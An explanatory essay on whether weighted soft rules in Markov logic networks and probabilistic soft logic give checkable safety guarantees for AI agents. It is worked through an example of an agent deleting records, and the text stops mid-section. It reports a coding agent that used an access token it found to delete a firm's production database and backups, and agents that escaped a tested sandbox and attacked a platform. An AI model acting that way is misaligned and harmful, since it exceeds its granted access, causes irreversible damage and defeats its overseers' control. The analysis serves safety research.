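# Whether weighted soft constraints on neural network outputs give checkable safety guarantees

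## Soft rules, weights and what counts as a guarantee

A soft constraint is a rule that a model's outputs may break for a penalty, and its weight is the number that sets the penalty. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation, where a solver may exceed a preferred limit if every alternative is worse. Machine learning researchers later attached weights to logical statements, first to build probability models and then to steer neural networks, and some recent safety filters for AI agents use the same approach. Soft constraints are attractive for safety because people can read a rule and its weight but not the parameters of a large network. Whether this readability lets anyone check how the model will behave depends a good deal on what "rule", "weight" and "guarantee" mean.

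### From an input to a distribution over outputs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit the examples. When the possible answers form a fixed list, the last step usually turns raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose an agent that manages customer records has three options for a record, and its network scores "delete" at 2, "ask the owner" at 1 and "leave alone" at 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

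*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) defines a network as a conditional probability of the output given the input. A language model likewise assigns probabilities to the next fragment of text, and the fragments together form a reply or a command. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also treats an agent as a distribution. At each step, the agent receives an observation and draws an action from that distribution.

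Softmax gives every option a positive probability, however low its score, so an agent that samples can choose any of them. In this case it will leave the record alone about one time in eleven. An agent that always takes the most probable option will delete the record every time it gets this request, but a slightly different request may still lead it to leave the record alone.

### Hard rules and soft ones

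A constraint is a condition on the outputs that often depends on the input. For the records agent, the condition is "delete a record only if its owner has consented". This rule uses two predicates, or yes-or-no properties: whether the agent deletes the record and whether the owner consented. It has one grounding, or concrete instance, for each record, so a database of 5,000 records yields 5,000 groundings. Other rules favour finishing the task, such as "if the task calls for clearing a record, delete it". The agent cannot satisfy both rules when the task calls for clearing a record whose owner has refused consent.

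On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, on written instructions as a safeguard: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Those instructions had no weights, but as with weighted soft constraints, an output could break them and still take effect.

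A hard constraint is a rule that no permitted output may break. Under the hard version of the consent rule, deletion without consent has probability zero, whatever the task, while the soft version leaves it possible. In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) introduced probability models that consist of weighted rules over true-or-false statements. Ordinary logic rules out any situation that violates a formula, but they soften this so that the situation becomes "less probable, but not impossible". A rule's weight is the difference in log probability between a situation that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it, other things being equal.

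*Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) considers a model with a single rule, "if R then S", of weight *w*, and shows that the probability of S given R is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Let R be "the agent deletes the record" and S "the owner consented". The probability that the agent deletes a record whose owner has not consented is then 1/(1 + e^w), which is 4.7% at weight 3, 0.67% at weight 5 and about 0.005% at weight 10. Suppose the consent rule has weight 3 and the task rule, with weight 2, calls for deleting the record. Without consent, deleting the record breaks the consent rule and keeping it breaks the task rule. The probability of deletion depends only on the difference between the two weights, which is 1, so it rises from 4.7% to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, even though the consent rule and its weight have not changed.

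A soft rule becomes a hard one as its weight approaches infinity. Hu and colleagues let the confidence in a rule range from zero to infinity, with infinity for rules that must always hold. Probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a language for weighted rules over degrees of truth, represents hard rules separately. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) defines soft rules as penalties with finite weights and hard rules as linear constraints, and gives any state that violates a constraint probability zero. Despite its name, PSL can therefore include hard rules, and a reader has to check which ones they are.

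One reason to soften a safety rule is that it may have exceptions. Richardson and Domingos observe that in most domains it is very hard to write down a non-trivial statement that is always true. The consent rule, for example, is awkward to apply when the owner has died or a court has ordered the erasure. Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason. Their filter extracts its rules from policy documents, and some of those rules are inaccurate or matter less for a given action. Giving them all infinite weight can produce many false alarms.

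The cost can enter at different moments, which causes some confusion. A designer may use it to recompute the probabilities each time the model acts, or give it to a separate filter that judges proposed actions. Or the designer may add it to the training loss, the quantity that training drives down, so that the network minimises its prediction error plus *w* times the violation. In that last case the penalty stops operating when training stops. (Engineers also call a network's parameters its "weights", an unlucky overlap. The weight of a rule is one number, which a person can set or an algorithm can learn from data.)

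### Five questions for a guarantee

A checkable guarantee is a statement about a deployed model's outputs, with stated scope and assumptions, that someone other than its maker can confirm. Such a statement has to answer five questions:

- Which object is it about?
- For which inputs does it hold?
- What failure rate does it permit?
- Under what assumptions does it hold?
- Who can check it?

It is easy to mistake what a guarantee covers. "The network never issues a delete command when the consent field is empty" is a claim about the network. "No delete command reaches the database without consent" also covers whatever stands between the network and the database. "No owner loses a record against their will" is a claim about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a model of the environment, a verifier can only establish relations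 between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. Technical guarantees also differ in what they cover. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) distinguishes proving a property of a network after training, overriding its unsafe decisions with a backup policy, and building the constraint into the network.

A failure rate means little unless we know which inputs it covers. A system that makes one wrongful deletion in 10,000 ordinary requests could still make one every time it receives a request that an attacker has carefully worded.

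Safety guarantees depend on their assumptions more than reports usually suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. The record supports a failure rate below one in a million miles, but it stops applying if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A proof also depends on assumptions, because its model of the world may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the proven property holds in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

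Outsiders can check a formal proof more easily than a claim based on testing. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that an outsider doesn't need to understand the AI system, or even the proof, because a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. The outsider does have to understand the specification and that checker. To check a claim based on testing, the outsider needs access to the model and some trust in how the tester chose the cases.

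### From proof to tendency

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and count levels 8 to 10 as strong. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, with formal proof as the special case where the bound is zero. Soft constraints need a coarser scale that also includes averages and tendencies, because soft-constraint methods often provide those.

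| Kind of guarantee, strongest first | Example for the records agent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every input | For every request in a stated set, the agent never deletes a record with an empty consent field | Requests outside the set; errors in the field |
| Check on each output | No delete command runs until a program has confirmed consent for that record | Routes around the program; what the agent does once blocked |
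| Bound on the failure rate | On requests like those in the test, at most 1 deletion in 10,000 lacks consent | Which deletions fail; requests unlike the test |
| Bound on an average | Across all records, the rule's mean score is at least 0.99 | Whether the shortfall is spread thinly or falls on a few owners |
| Tendency | Training reduced deletions without consent | The size of the remaining risk on any new request |

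Proof comes first because no finite number of passed tests can show that a program has no exploit when the possible cases are unlimited. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains this in terms of logic. One example is enough to show that a program has an exploit, but showing that it has none requires a proof that covers every case. Kang and Kim illustrate the point with an event of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment had been tested and validated, but the agents got out by chaining vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

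Checking each output requires much less than a proof about all behaviour, because the check only has to cover the case at hand. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough, but that a single output can carry its own certificate, which a program can check efficiently. The order of the top two rows is debatable. If the database can be reached only through the check, the system as a whole obeys the rule on every request, even though many of the network's outputs may violate it. The check ranks lower here because it catches the problem only when the agent is about to act, and a blocked agent still has to do something.

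An average score gives the failure rate directly if the rule scores each case as either kept or broken, but not if it allows degrees of truth. For example, a mean score of 0.99 over 1,000 records could come from ten outright violations and 990 perfect cases, or from a shortfall of 0.01 on every record.

### The argument that weighted rules can be checked

The argument below, that weighted rules give checkable safety guarantees, is a reconstruction from claims made by their supporters, none of whom states it in full.

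1. The rule, as the system scores it, means what its reader takes it to mean.
2. The weight shows how far other considerations can override the rule.
3. The rule binds the model that people actually use.
4. Someone other than the maker can confirm all this.

If all four conditions hold, a person who reads the rules and the weights knows something definite about how the model behaves, and can hold its developer accountable if it behaves otherwise.

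The first premise is the oldest. Hu and colleagues propose logic rules as a way to "reduce uninterpretability" in neural networks and to transfer human intention into a model that otherwise learns only from labelled examples. They were writing about sentiment analysis and the recognition of names in text, and others have extended the idea to safety. *Hinge-loss Markov Random Fields* (2013) likewise says that PSL makes a powerful class of models "interpretable, flexible, and expressive". Chen and colleagues go further with a filter that extracts what they call "verifiable rules" from regulations and company policies. A language model then rewrites the rules until a tool can observe each predicate and mark it true or false.

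For the second premise, Richardson and Domingos say that a weight reflects how strong a constraint is, and Chen and colleagues say that their learned weights capture the relative importance of each rule in the filter's decision. Neither statement gives a maximum rate of violation. The reconstruction adds the step from "relative importance" to "how far the rule can be overridden".

Claims about the third premise vary most. Hu and colleagues train the network to imitate a rule-adjusted version of itself, and a user may then deploy either version. Chen and colleagues say their filter enforces explicit compliance with safety policy on another agent's actions. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *PL-Guard*. Their filter estimates the probability of each predicate, applies logical rules to the estimates and passes a recommendation to the language model that writes the final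 reply. They concede that this model may ignore the recommendation or follow it only in part.

Chatterji and colleagues make their strongest claims about the fourth premise. They write that their filter makes its intermediate steps "explicit and auditable", because a reader can see the probability of each predicate and rule, trace an error to the step that caused it, and edit the policy without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues' filter also reports which rules an action violated and explains its decision, and human experts may review the rules beforehand.

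Papers on hard constraints almost routinely start from the opposite view. Min and Azizan write that penalties offer "no guarantee of constraint satisfaction", especially on inputs far from the training data. In their comparison of methods, the soft approach can handle any constraint without losing expressive power, but is marked "No" for constraint satisfaction. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026), *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) say much the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each paper uses the point to motivate a rival method and the two HardNet papers share two authors.

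A simple example shows why a weighted penalty does not guarantee that an output obeys a rule. Suppose the training target is 5 but a rule caps the output at 4, and training minimises (y − 5)² + w(y − 4)² for any output *y* above the cap. The minimum is at 4 + 1/(1 + w), which is 4.1 for a weight of 9 and 4.01 for a weight of 99, and no finite weight brings it down to 4. A penalty proportional to the excess, rather than to its square, would bring the output to exactly 4 once the weight is 2 or more, but only for this training example. It would not show that the network obeys the rule on inputs it has not seen.

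This objection is that penalties in the training loss do not give a guarantee in the sense of the table's top row, so it bears mainly on the third premise. It does not cover a rule that a filter applies to each action as it comes, or a bound on the failure rate, which is a weaker claim than such a guarantee. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), a paper on control systems, challenges the second premise. It notes that under penalty training, the size of the violations depends on the penalty weights and on the arbitrary scale of the function that defines the constraint, so the same weight can permit a small breach in one formulation and a large one in another.

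## How soft logic scores a rule

The argument for checkability first assumes that a rule, as the system scores it, means what a reader thinks it means. Ordinary logic leaves little room for misunderstanding. Each statement is either true or false, and the rule "if Delete then Consent" fails only when the agent deleted the record and the owner did not consent. Soft logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so it needs arithmetic for "and", "or" and "not". That arithmetic determines what a score means, but a reader can't see it in the text of the rule.

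### Arithmetic for "and", "or" and "not"

PSL uses operators that take their name from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. For two statements with degrees *a* and *b*, they are:

- not *a* = 1 − *a*
- *a* or *b* = min(*a* + *b*, 1)
- *a* and *b* = max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0)

When each degree is either 0 or 1, the results match ordinary logic. For degrees in between, "or" adds the degrees and stops at 1, while "and" adds the amounts by which they fall short of 1. If two statements each have degree 0.6, each falls 0.4 short, so joining them with "and" gives a statement that falls 0.8 short and has degree 0.2.

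In ordinary logic, "if Delete then Consent" is equivalent to "not Delete, or Consent", so an if-then rule doesn't need its own operator. If *D* and *C* are the degrees of truth of Delete and Consent, the rule's degree of truth is min(1 − *D* + *C*, 1). Its distance to satisfaction is 1 minus that degree, or max(*D* − *C*, 0). The rule therefore adds no penalty when Consent is at least as true as Delete; otherwise, the penalty grows with the gap. For a rule with two conditions, "if A and B then C", the degree of "A and B" replaces *D*, and the distance is max(*A* + *B* − 1 − *C*, 0).

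Lee and Wang (2016), in *On the Semantic Relationship between Probabilistic Soft Logic and Markov Logic*, prove that with these operators the gap between condition and conclusion always equals 1 minus the rule's degree of truth. They also show that standard rewritings do not change the score. "If there is no consent, do not delete" scores the same as the original, so two people who phrase the rule in these different ways will agree on its score. With other operators, the gap does not always equal 1 minus the degree of truth. Lee and Wang give an example with the Gödel family, in which "and" takes the smaller of two degrees. For a condition at 0.6 and a conclusion at 0.4, the gap is 0.2, but the rule falls 0.6 short of full truth.

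### From rules to a probability density

Stephen Bach and colleagues define PSL, which turns a list of such rules into a probability model, in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*. PSL first grounds every rule by applying it to particular cases. Each statement about a case, such as "the agent deletes record 17", becomes a variable between 0 and 1. The data fix some of these variables, and a solver finds the others.

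A programmer can declare a predicate closed, meaning that the data cover it completely, and PSL then sets any missing entry to 0. If Consent is closed, a missing entry counts as no consent and the rule penalises deletion. If the rule is instead "if Delete then not Refused", with Refused closed, a missing entry counts as no refusal and deletion incurs no penalty, even though many readers would take the two rules for the same policy.

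Each grounding of a weighted rule then becomes a penalty of the form

φ(*y*) = (max{ℓ(*y*), 0})^*p*

where *y* stands for the unknown degrees, ℓ is a linear function of them and *p* is 1 or 2. For the consent rule, ℓ is *D* − *C*. Mathematicians call this a hinge loss because its graph lies flat at zero and then bends upwards. With *p* = 2, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a distance of 0.1 costs only 0.01.

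PSL multiplies each penalty by its rule's weight and adds up the results, which gives a total *f*(*y*) = Σ *w*ⱼφⱼ(*y*). The model's density is

P(*y*) = exp(−*f*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the integral of exp(−*f*) over all permitted states and makes the total probability 1. Bach and colleagues call this a hinge-loss Markov random field. (A Markov random field is a probability model that combines many local scores, each of which usually involves only a few variables.) States with a lower total penalty have a higher density. It has to be a density because the degrees vary continuously, so that only a range of values, such as "*D* above 0.5", has a positive probability.

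To make a prediction, PSL looks for the state with the highest density, which is the state with the lowest total penalty. This problem is convex, meaning roughly that the penalty is shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the true one. The larger of zero and a linear function is convex, and so is its square. Adding such terms with nonnegative weights gives a total that is also convex. If the variables could only be 0 or 1, the same search would be NP-hard, and no efficient method could solve every case unless P = NP. Convexity lets the solver find the state with the lowest total penalty, but that state may still break some of the rules.

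A developer can make a rule hard by leaving out its weight. The rule then becomes a linear constraint, here *D* − *C* ≤ 0, which limits the search to a convex region with flat sides, so the search remains easy. This lets the developer make the consent rule hard and leave "finish the task" soft.

However, a hard rule in PSL constrains only degrees of truth. For example, PSL turns the requirement that the agent choose exactly one of "delete", "ask the owner" and "leave alone" into a condition that the three degrees add up to 1. The values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 meet this condition exactly, although none of the three actions has a degree as high as 0.5.

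### What happens when the agent has to act

An agent either sends a delete command or doesn't, so a degree of truth such as 0.55 has to be converted to yes or no. The simplest method is to count anything above 0.5 as true and everything else as false.

Suppose Delete has degree 0.55 and Consent 0.45. The rule's degree of truth is min(1 − 0.55 + 0.45, 1) = 0.9, so soft logic scores it as 90% satisfied. After the cut turns these degrees into true or false, the agent deletes the record without the owner's consent, which breaks the rule outright. A smaller distance also doesn't mean a safer state, as the following values show.

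| Delete | Consent | Distance to satisfaction | After cutting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Deletes without consent |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Deletes with consent |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Does not delete |

The third state is four times as far from satisfaction as the first, yet it is the first that breaks the rule.

Treating a distance of 0.1 as a warning and requiring zero works for the consent rule but fails for rules with more conditions. Consider the rule "if a file contains personal data and the agent sends it outside the company, then the owner has consented". Suppose each condition has degree 0.6 and the conclusion has degree 0.2. The two conditions together have degree 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the degree of the conclusion, so the distance is exactly 0. After the cut, however, both conditions are true and the conclusion is false, which means the agent has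 sent out personal data without consent.

No weight can fix this, because any weight times zero is zero. Making the rule hard does not help, since the hard version requires only that *A* + *B* − 1 − *C* be at most 0, and this state meets that condition. The problem here comes from the degrees of truth themselves, whereas the previous section's objection to penalties was that a finite weight leaves some violation in place.

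The problem gets worse as a rule acquires conditions. For *n* statements, the Łukasiewicz "and" is the sum of their degrees minus (*n* − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Five conditions at 0.8 each give 0, and so do ten at 0.9. In either case, the rule is fully satisfied whatever the conclusion, so a rule with ten conditions has no effect until they average more than 0.9. *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that a Łukasiewicz "and" can be completely false when none of its parts is. This matters for safety rules because policies written by lawyers tend to have many qualifying conditions.

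The score also depends on the family of operators. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) tabulates several families, all of which agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1. If we read the two-condition rule as "not both conditions, or the conclusion", the same three degrees give a score of 1 with the Łukasiewicz operators, 0.4 with Gödel's and about 0.71 with a family that multiplies degrees.

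### An "and" that averages

Hu and colleagues use soft logic to teach a network about sentences of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". Their rule is that the whole sentence is positive if and only if the clause after "but" is positive. It consists of two implications, one in each direction, joined by "and".

Let *s* be the network's probability that the second clause is positive. If the sentence's label is "positive", "if the sentence is positive, so is the clause" scores *s*, and the converse scores 1. Hu and colleagues join the two with a second kind of "and" that averages its parts, so the rule scores (1 + *s*)/2. If the label is "negative", the rule scores (2 − *s*)/2.

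Now suppose the network is certain that "the acting is superb" is positive, so *s* = 1, and the label for the whole sentence is "negative". This label breaks the rule completely, yet the score is 0.5. The opposite mistake also scores 0.5. Any label fully satisfies one of the two implications, so the average is never below 0.5. With the Łukasiewicz "and", the score would be 0, and Hu and colleagues remark in a footnote that this version is probably more intuitive.

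The averaging form can be a reasonable choice. Like the other version, it favours the positive label whenever *s* is above 0.5, although it halves the difference between the two labels' scores. It can also be sensible to count how many parts of a requirement an output meets. But the scores can mislead anyone who reads them as evidence of compliance. If each complete violation still scores 0.5, a mean of 0.99 over 1,000 all-or-nothing cases corresponds to 20 violations, whereas it would correspond to 10 if each violation scored 0.

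Sentences the rule does not apply to raise the mean further, because an if-then rule with a false condition scores 1. In the three review datasets Hu and colleagues used, about 15% of sentences contain the word "but". If all of those had the "A but B" form and a model completely broke the rule on every one, the mean score over all sentences would still be 0.925.

### Degree of truth and probability

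A value of 0.55 for Delete could mean that the agent deleted 55% of the record, which is a degree of truth, or that there is a 55% chance it will delete the whole record, which is a probability. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) applies degrees of truth to vague statements, which can be more or less true, and uses probability to measure belief in statements that are either true or false.

The two also combine differently. The degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. The probability of "A and B" depends as well on how the two are related. Suppose the agent deletes a record with probability 0.55, and the owner has consented with probability 0.45. The chance of a deletion without consent could be:

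- 10%, if the agent deletes every record with consent and a few others;
- about 30%, if deletion and consent are unrelated;
- 55%, if the agent deletes only records without consent.

Soft logic gives a distance of 0.1 in all three situations, which is the lowest of these figures. The probability of "X or Y" can never exceed the sum of the two probabilities, and the Łukasiewicz "or" is that sum, capped at 1. The distance to satisfaction is therefore the lowest chance of violation that the separate probabilities allow, so reading it as a failure rate assumes the most favourable case. For the rule about personal data, the distance of 0 is compatible with a 29% chance of violation if the three statements are independent, and with up to 60% if they are not.

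Soft logic can give a rare combination of events a score of 0. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) works through a model in which a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05. It lists all 16 possible worlds, meaning complete assignments of true and false to the model's four statements, and adds up the probabilities of those in which both events happen. The total is 0.005, but the Łukasiewicz "and" of 0.1 and 0.05 is 0. A dangerous combination with a 1-in-200 chance of happening is too likely to neglect in a safety rule.

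A soft-logic score is easy to mistake for a probability, because neural network outputs are usually probabilities and many systems feed them straight into soft-logic operators. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) observes that Łukasiewicz logic does not lead training to solutions in which the rule holds with probability 1. For example, suppose a network that recognises traffic lights should obey the rule "not red, or not green". If it gives each colour a probability of 0.5, then "not red" and "not green" also score 0.5 each. The Łukasiewicz score for the rule is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum, so training has nothing left to correct. But if the network drew the two colours independently, it would report both, and break the rule, a quarter of the time.

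The main reason to still use degrees of truth is that they take less computation than possible worlds. The number of possible worlds doubles with every yes-or-no statement, so 20 statements already give more than a million. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) calls this a combinatorial explosion and notes that fuzzy logic, the general name for logics with degrees of truth, is more efficient. Van Krieken likewise writes that probabilistic logics have the better-defined meaning but that exact inference with them is intractable.

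The 2020 paper on statistical relational AI criticizes researchers for seldom applying fuzzy logic to problems that are actually vague and instead using it as "a continuous surrogate of Boolean logic". Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, call this use "relatively naive". They point out that probabilistic logic adds a layer on top of ordinary logic, whereas fuzzy logic is a different logic with different theorems. They warn that the connection with the original rules weakens further when a system chains several steps of inference.

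### PSL beside Markov logic

PSL and Markov logic networks both attach weights to rules and use the exponential of a weighted sum. In a Markov logic network, each grounding of a rule either holds or fails, while in PSL a grounding can partly fail, because PSL puts a probability distribution over degrees of truth. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) likewise describes NeuPSL, which combines PSL with neural networks, as softening the truth values and then putting a probability distribution over them.

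The difference shows up even with a single rule. Suppose the data record that the owner has not consented, the consent rule has weight 3 and no other rule applies. The Markov logic network deletes with probability 4.7%, as calculated in the previous section. In PSL, with the unsquared penalty, the density of *D* is proportional to e^(−3*D*), and the probability that *D* exceeds 0.5 is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%, nearly four times as high. The 18% is the chance of a deletion only if the system draws a degree at random and deletes if it exceeds 0.5.

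Lee and Wang show that when every degree is 0 or 1, PSL's density for a state is proportional to the weight that Markov logic gives it, so the two systems rank these states identically. Their most probable states can still differ, because PSL can give a higher density to a state with degrees between 0 and 1. Lee and Wang's example has two rules of weight 1, "if not *p*, then *p*" and "not *p*". In ordinary logic the first is equivalent to "*p*", so the rules contradict each other, and whichever value *p* takes, one rule fails with a penalty of 1. In PSL, *p* = 0.5 satisfies the first rule fully and the second by half. The total penalty is then 0.5, which makes this the most probable state.

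To close the gap, Lee and Wang add a "crispifying" rule for each statement: "if *p* or *p*, then *p*". In Łukasiewicz logic, this rule is completely true only when *p* is 0 or 1. As its weight grows without limit, it forces *p* to one of those values, and the most probable states become the same as in Markov logic. But PSL does not allow "or" in the condition of a rule, because such a rule can break the convexity that makes PSL fast. The penalty for this one is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which peaks at *p* = 0.5, so the total penalty is no longer convex.

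### Where zero distance does mean that the rule holds

The best defence of degrees of truth is that some quantities are graded. Bach and colleagues mention whether a sensor reading is high, how similar two entities are and how strongly a cell expresses a protein. Such values need no cutoff at 0.5, so the problems with the cutoff do not arise. Suppose a rule limits an agent to its allotted share of a server's memory. If its share is 0.45 and it uses 0.55, the distance of 0.1 means that it has exceeded its share by a tenth of the server's memory. A distance of 0 means that it has kept to the rule.

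What the numbers measure matters even for graded quantities. Suppose Delete is the fraction of a record's fields that the agent deleted, and Consent is the fraction that the owner agreed to lose. If Delete is 0.55 and Consent is 0.45, the agent deleted at least 10% of the fields without consent. If the owner had agreed to lose only the fields that the agent kept, the agent deleted 55% without consent.

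Bach and colleagues allow PSL's variables to represent naturally continuous quantities, degrees of belief, confidences or rankings, usually depending on the application. They regard this flexibility as a strength because the same algorithm works for all of them. But an outside checker can't tell from the formulas alone what a score of 0.9 means, so the developer has to say what each predicate's degree measures.

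Under some conditions, zero distance also means that true-or-false outputs satisfy the rule. The simplest is that every degree is already 0 or 1, since soft logic is then the same as ordinary logic. A rule of the form "if D then C" also holds for intermediate values if the same cut-off applies to both statements. Zero distance means that the degree of D is no greater than the degree of C, so any cut-off that makes D true also makes C true.

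Longer rules need a margin that depends on *m*, the number of conditions and conclusions in the rule. A rule with zero distance still holds after the cut if every degree is less than 1/*m* away from 0 or 1. This is because the rule is equivalent to an "or" of *m* parts, with the conditions negated. At zero distance, the degrees of these parts add up to at least 1, so at least one part has degree 1/*m* or more. Given the margin, that part must be above 1 − 1/*m*, so it stays true after the cut. For two conditions and a conclusion, every degree has to be below 1/3 or above 2/3, which rules out the values of 0.6 in the example about personal data. With ten conditions and a conclusion, the margin shrinks to 1/11.

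To apply this test, a checker needs the individual degrees, not just the rule's score. (Bach and colleagues also discuss a guarantee for converting degrees to true or false by a randomised method, but it concerns the total weight of the rules that hold, not any particular rule.) It is often easier to use a cutoff to convert the degrees to true or false before scoring the rule. Each case then has a distance of 0 or 1, and the average distance over the cases to which the rule applies is an ordinary failure rate. The developer can still use the soft score for training or search, where its smooth slope is useful.

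## What a rule's weight promises

The second premise of the argument for checkability is that a weight shows how far other considerations can override its rule. But a reader who knows only that the consent rule has weight 5 cannot work out how strong the competing considerations must be before the agent deletes a record against the owner's wishes. That depends on the weight's size relative to the other weights, the number of cases, the shape of the penalty and the way the system turns scores into actions. A developer who controls all of these can choose a finite weight that puts a rule strictly first, and some recent theorems give the size it needs.

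### How small weights add up

Suppose the consent rule has weight 5, and the task rule is "if a ticket asks the agent to clear a record, the agent deletes it", with weight 2. The consent rule has one grounding for each record, but the task rule has one for each pair of ticket and record. If there are two tickets to clear a record whose owner has not consented, keeping the record breaks two groundings, for a penalty of 4, and deleting it breaks one, for a penalty of 5. An agent that minimises the total penalty therefore keeps the record. A third ticket for the same record raises the penalty for keeping it to 6, so the agent deletes it, although nobody has changed a rule or a weight.

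In *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, Bach and colleagues likewise say that a weight indicates how important a constraint is relative to the others. If a developer multiplies every weight by ten, every state's penalty grows tenfold, so the state with the lowest total penalty stays the same. But a system that samples from the distribution behaves differently. In a Markov logic network with weights 5 and 2, two tickets give a 27% chance of deletion and three give 73%. With weights 50 and 20, the chances are 0.005% and 99.995%.

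*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* warns that the size of a penalty also depends on the unit of measurement. If an agent exceeds its share of a server's memory by a tenth of the total, the excess is 0.1 as a fraction but 10 in percentage points. With the same weight, using percentage points makes a linear penalty 100 times as large and a squared penalty 10,000 times as large.

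### The same weights on a larger database

Even when a weight makes a violation unlikely for each record, at least one violation can be almost certain in a large database. If 5,000 owners have refused, the 0.67% chance of a wrongful deletion at weight 5 means about 33 wrongful deletions on average, and the chance of none is practically zero. To bring the average down to 0.01 for *n* records whose owners have refused, the weight has to be about ln(100*n*), which is 13 for 5,000 records and 20 for 5 million.

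Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, proves a similar result for a rule whose cases overlap. The rule limits how many direct links each member of a network may have. For a network of fixed size, the probability that every member obeys the rule approaches 1 as the weight grows, but for a fixed weight it approaches 0 as the network grows. The proof starts from a network in which everyone obeys the rule and gives one member a few extra links. This breaks a limited number of groundings, so the new network is less probable by a factor that does not depend on the network's size. But any of the *n* members could receive the extra links, so when *n* is large enough, the networks with a violation are together far more probable than those without one.

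Rules about pairs gain strength especially fast as objects are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. In another of Koponen's examples, rules favour giving any two objects the same colour, with a modest weight equivalent to 0.69 on the scale used here. For the records agent, this could mean "treat any two records alike". With five records, the agent already has a 98% chance of deleting all or none of them, compared with 6% if it decided each one by a coin toss.

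Suppose we add the consent rule with weight 5. The agent deletes four records with consent, but the owner of a fifth has refused. Keeping the fifth record breaks eight groundings of the earlier rule, because that rule counts each pair in both orders. Their total weight is 5.5, more than the consent rule's 5, so the agent deletes the fifth record too. With only three other records, the total would be 4.2 and the agent would keep the record whose owner refused.

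Most applications of Markov logic assume that the data a model is used on is similar in size to its training data, according to *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (2018), which proposes adjusting the weights to the size of the database. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021) describes how the method counts the cases each statement in a rule can connect to, then divides the rule's weight by the largest count. In the ticket example, a statement such as "the agent deletes record 17" connects to every ticket, so the method divides the task rule's weight by the number of tickets. If there are 100 tickets, each counts for 0.02 and all of them together count for at most 2, so the task rule can never outweigh a consent rule of weight 5.

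The adjustment fails for other rules. Weitkämper considers a rule of the form "if P, then R(*x*)", where P is a single statement and *x* ranges over many objects. Suppose P is "a legal hold is in force", R(*x*) is "the agent keeps record *x*", and the model has to infer whether there is a hold because the data do not show it. At weight 3 and with one record, the probability of a hold is 34%, and the agent keeps the record with probability 66%. With ten records, the probability of a hold drops to 0.16%, and the agent keeps any given record with probability 50%, the same as if there were no rule.

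This happens because all 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted records satisfy the rule when there is no hold, but only one does when there is. Raising the weight does not help, and adjusting it to the number of records gives each record a 51% chance of being kept. The problem disappears if the data show a legal hold, since each record then has a 95% chance of being kept under the original weight.

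Koponen writes that weights learned on one database can "lose their meaning" on a sufficiently large one, and that no known adjustment prevents this in every case. In other models, the weights still matter without any adjustment. Weitkämper thinks the choice between adjusted and ordinary weights depends partly on what the rule means, since adjusted weights respond to the proportion of cases and ordinary weights to their number. Neither suits the consent rule, because an owner's refusal should stand however many tickets ask for deletion and whatever share of all tickets they make up.

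### Linear and squared penalties

In PSL, the developer also chooses between a linear and a squared penalty. Bach and colleagues compare them in a problem with one unknown degree of truth, *y*, where one rule favours 0 and the other favours 1. For the records agent, *y* can be the degree of truth of Delete when the owner has not consented. The consent rule, with weight *w*₁, favours 0, and the task rule, with weight *w*₂, favours 1.

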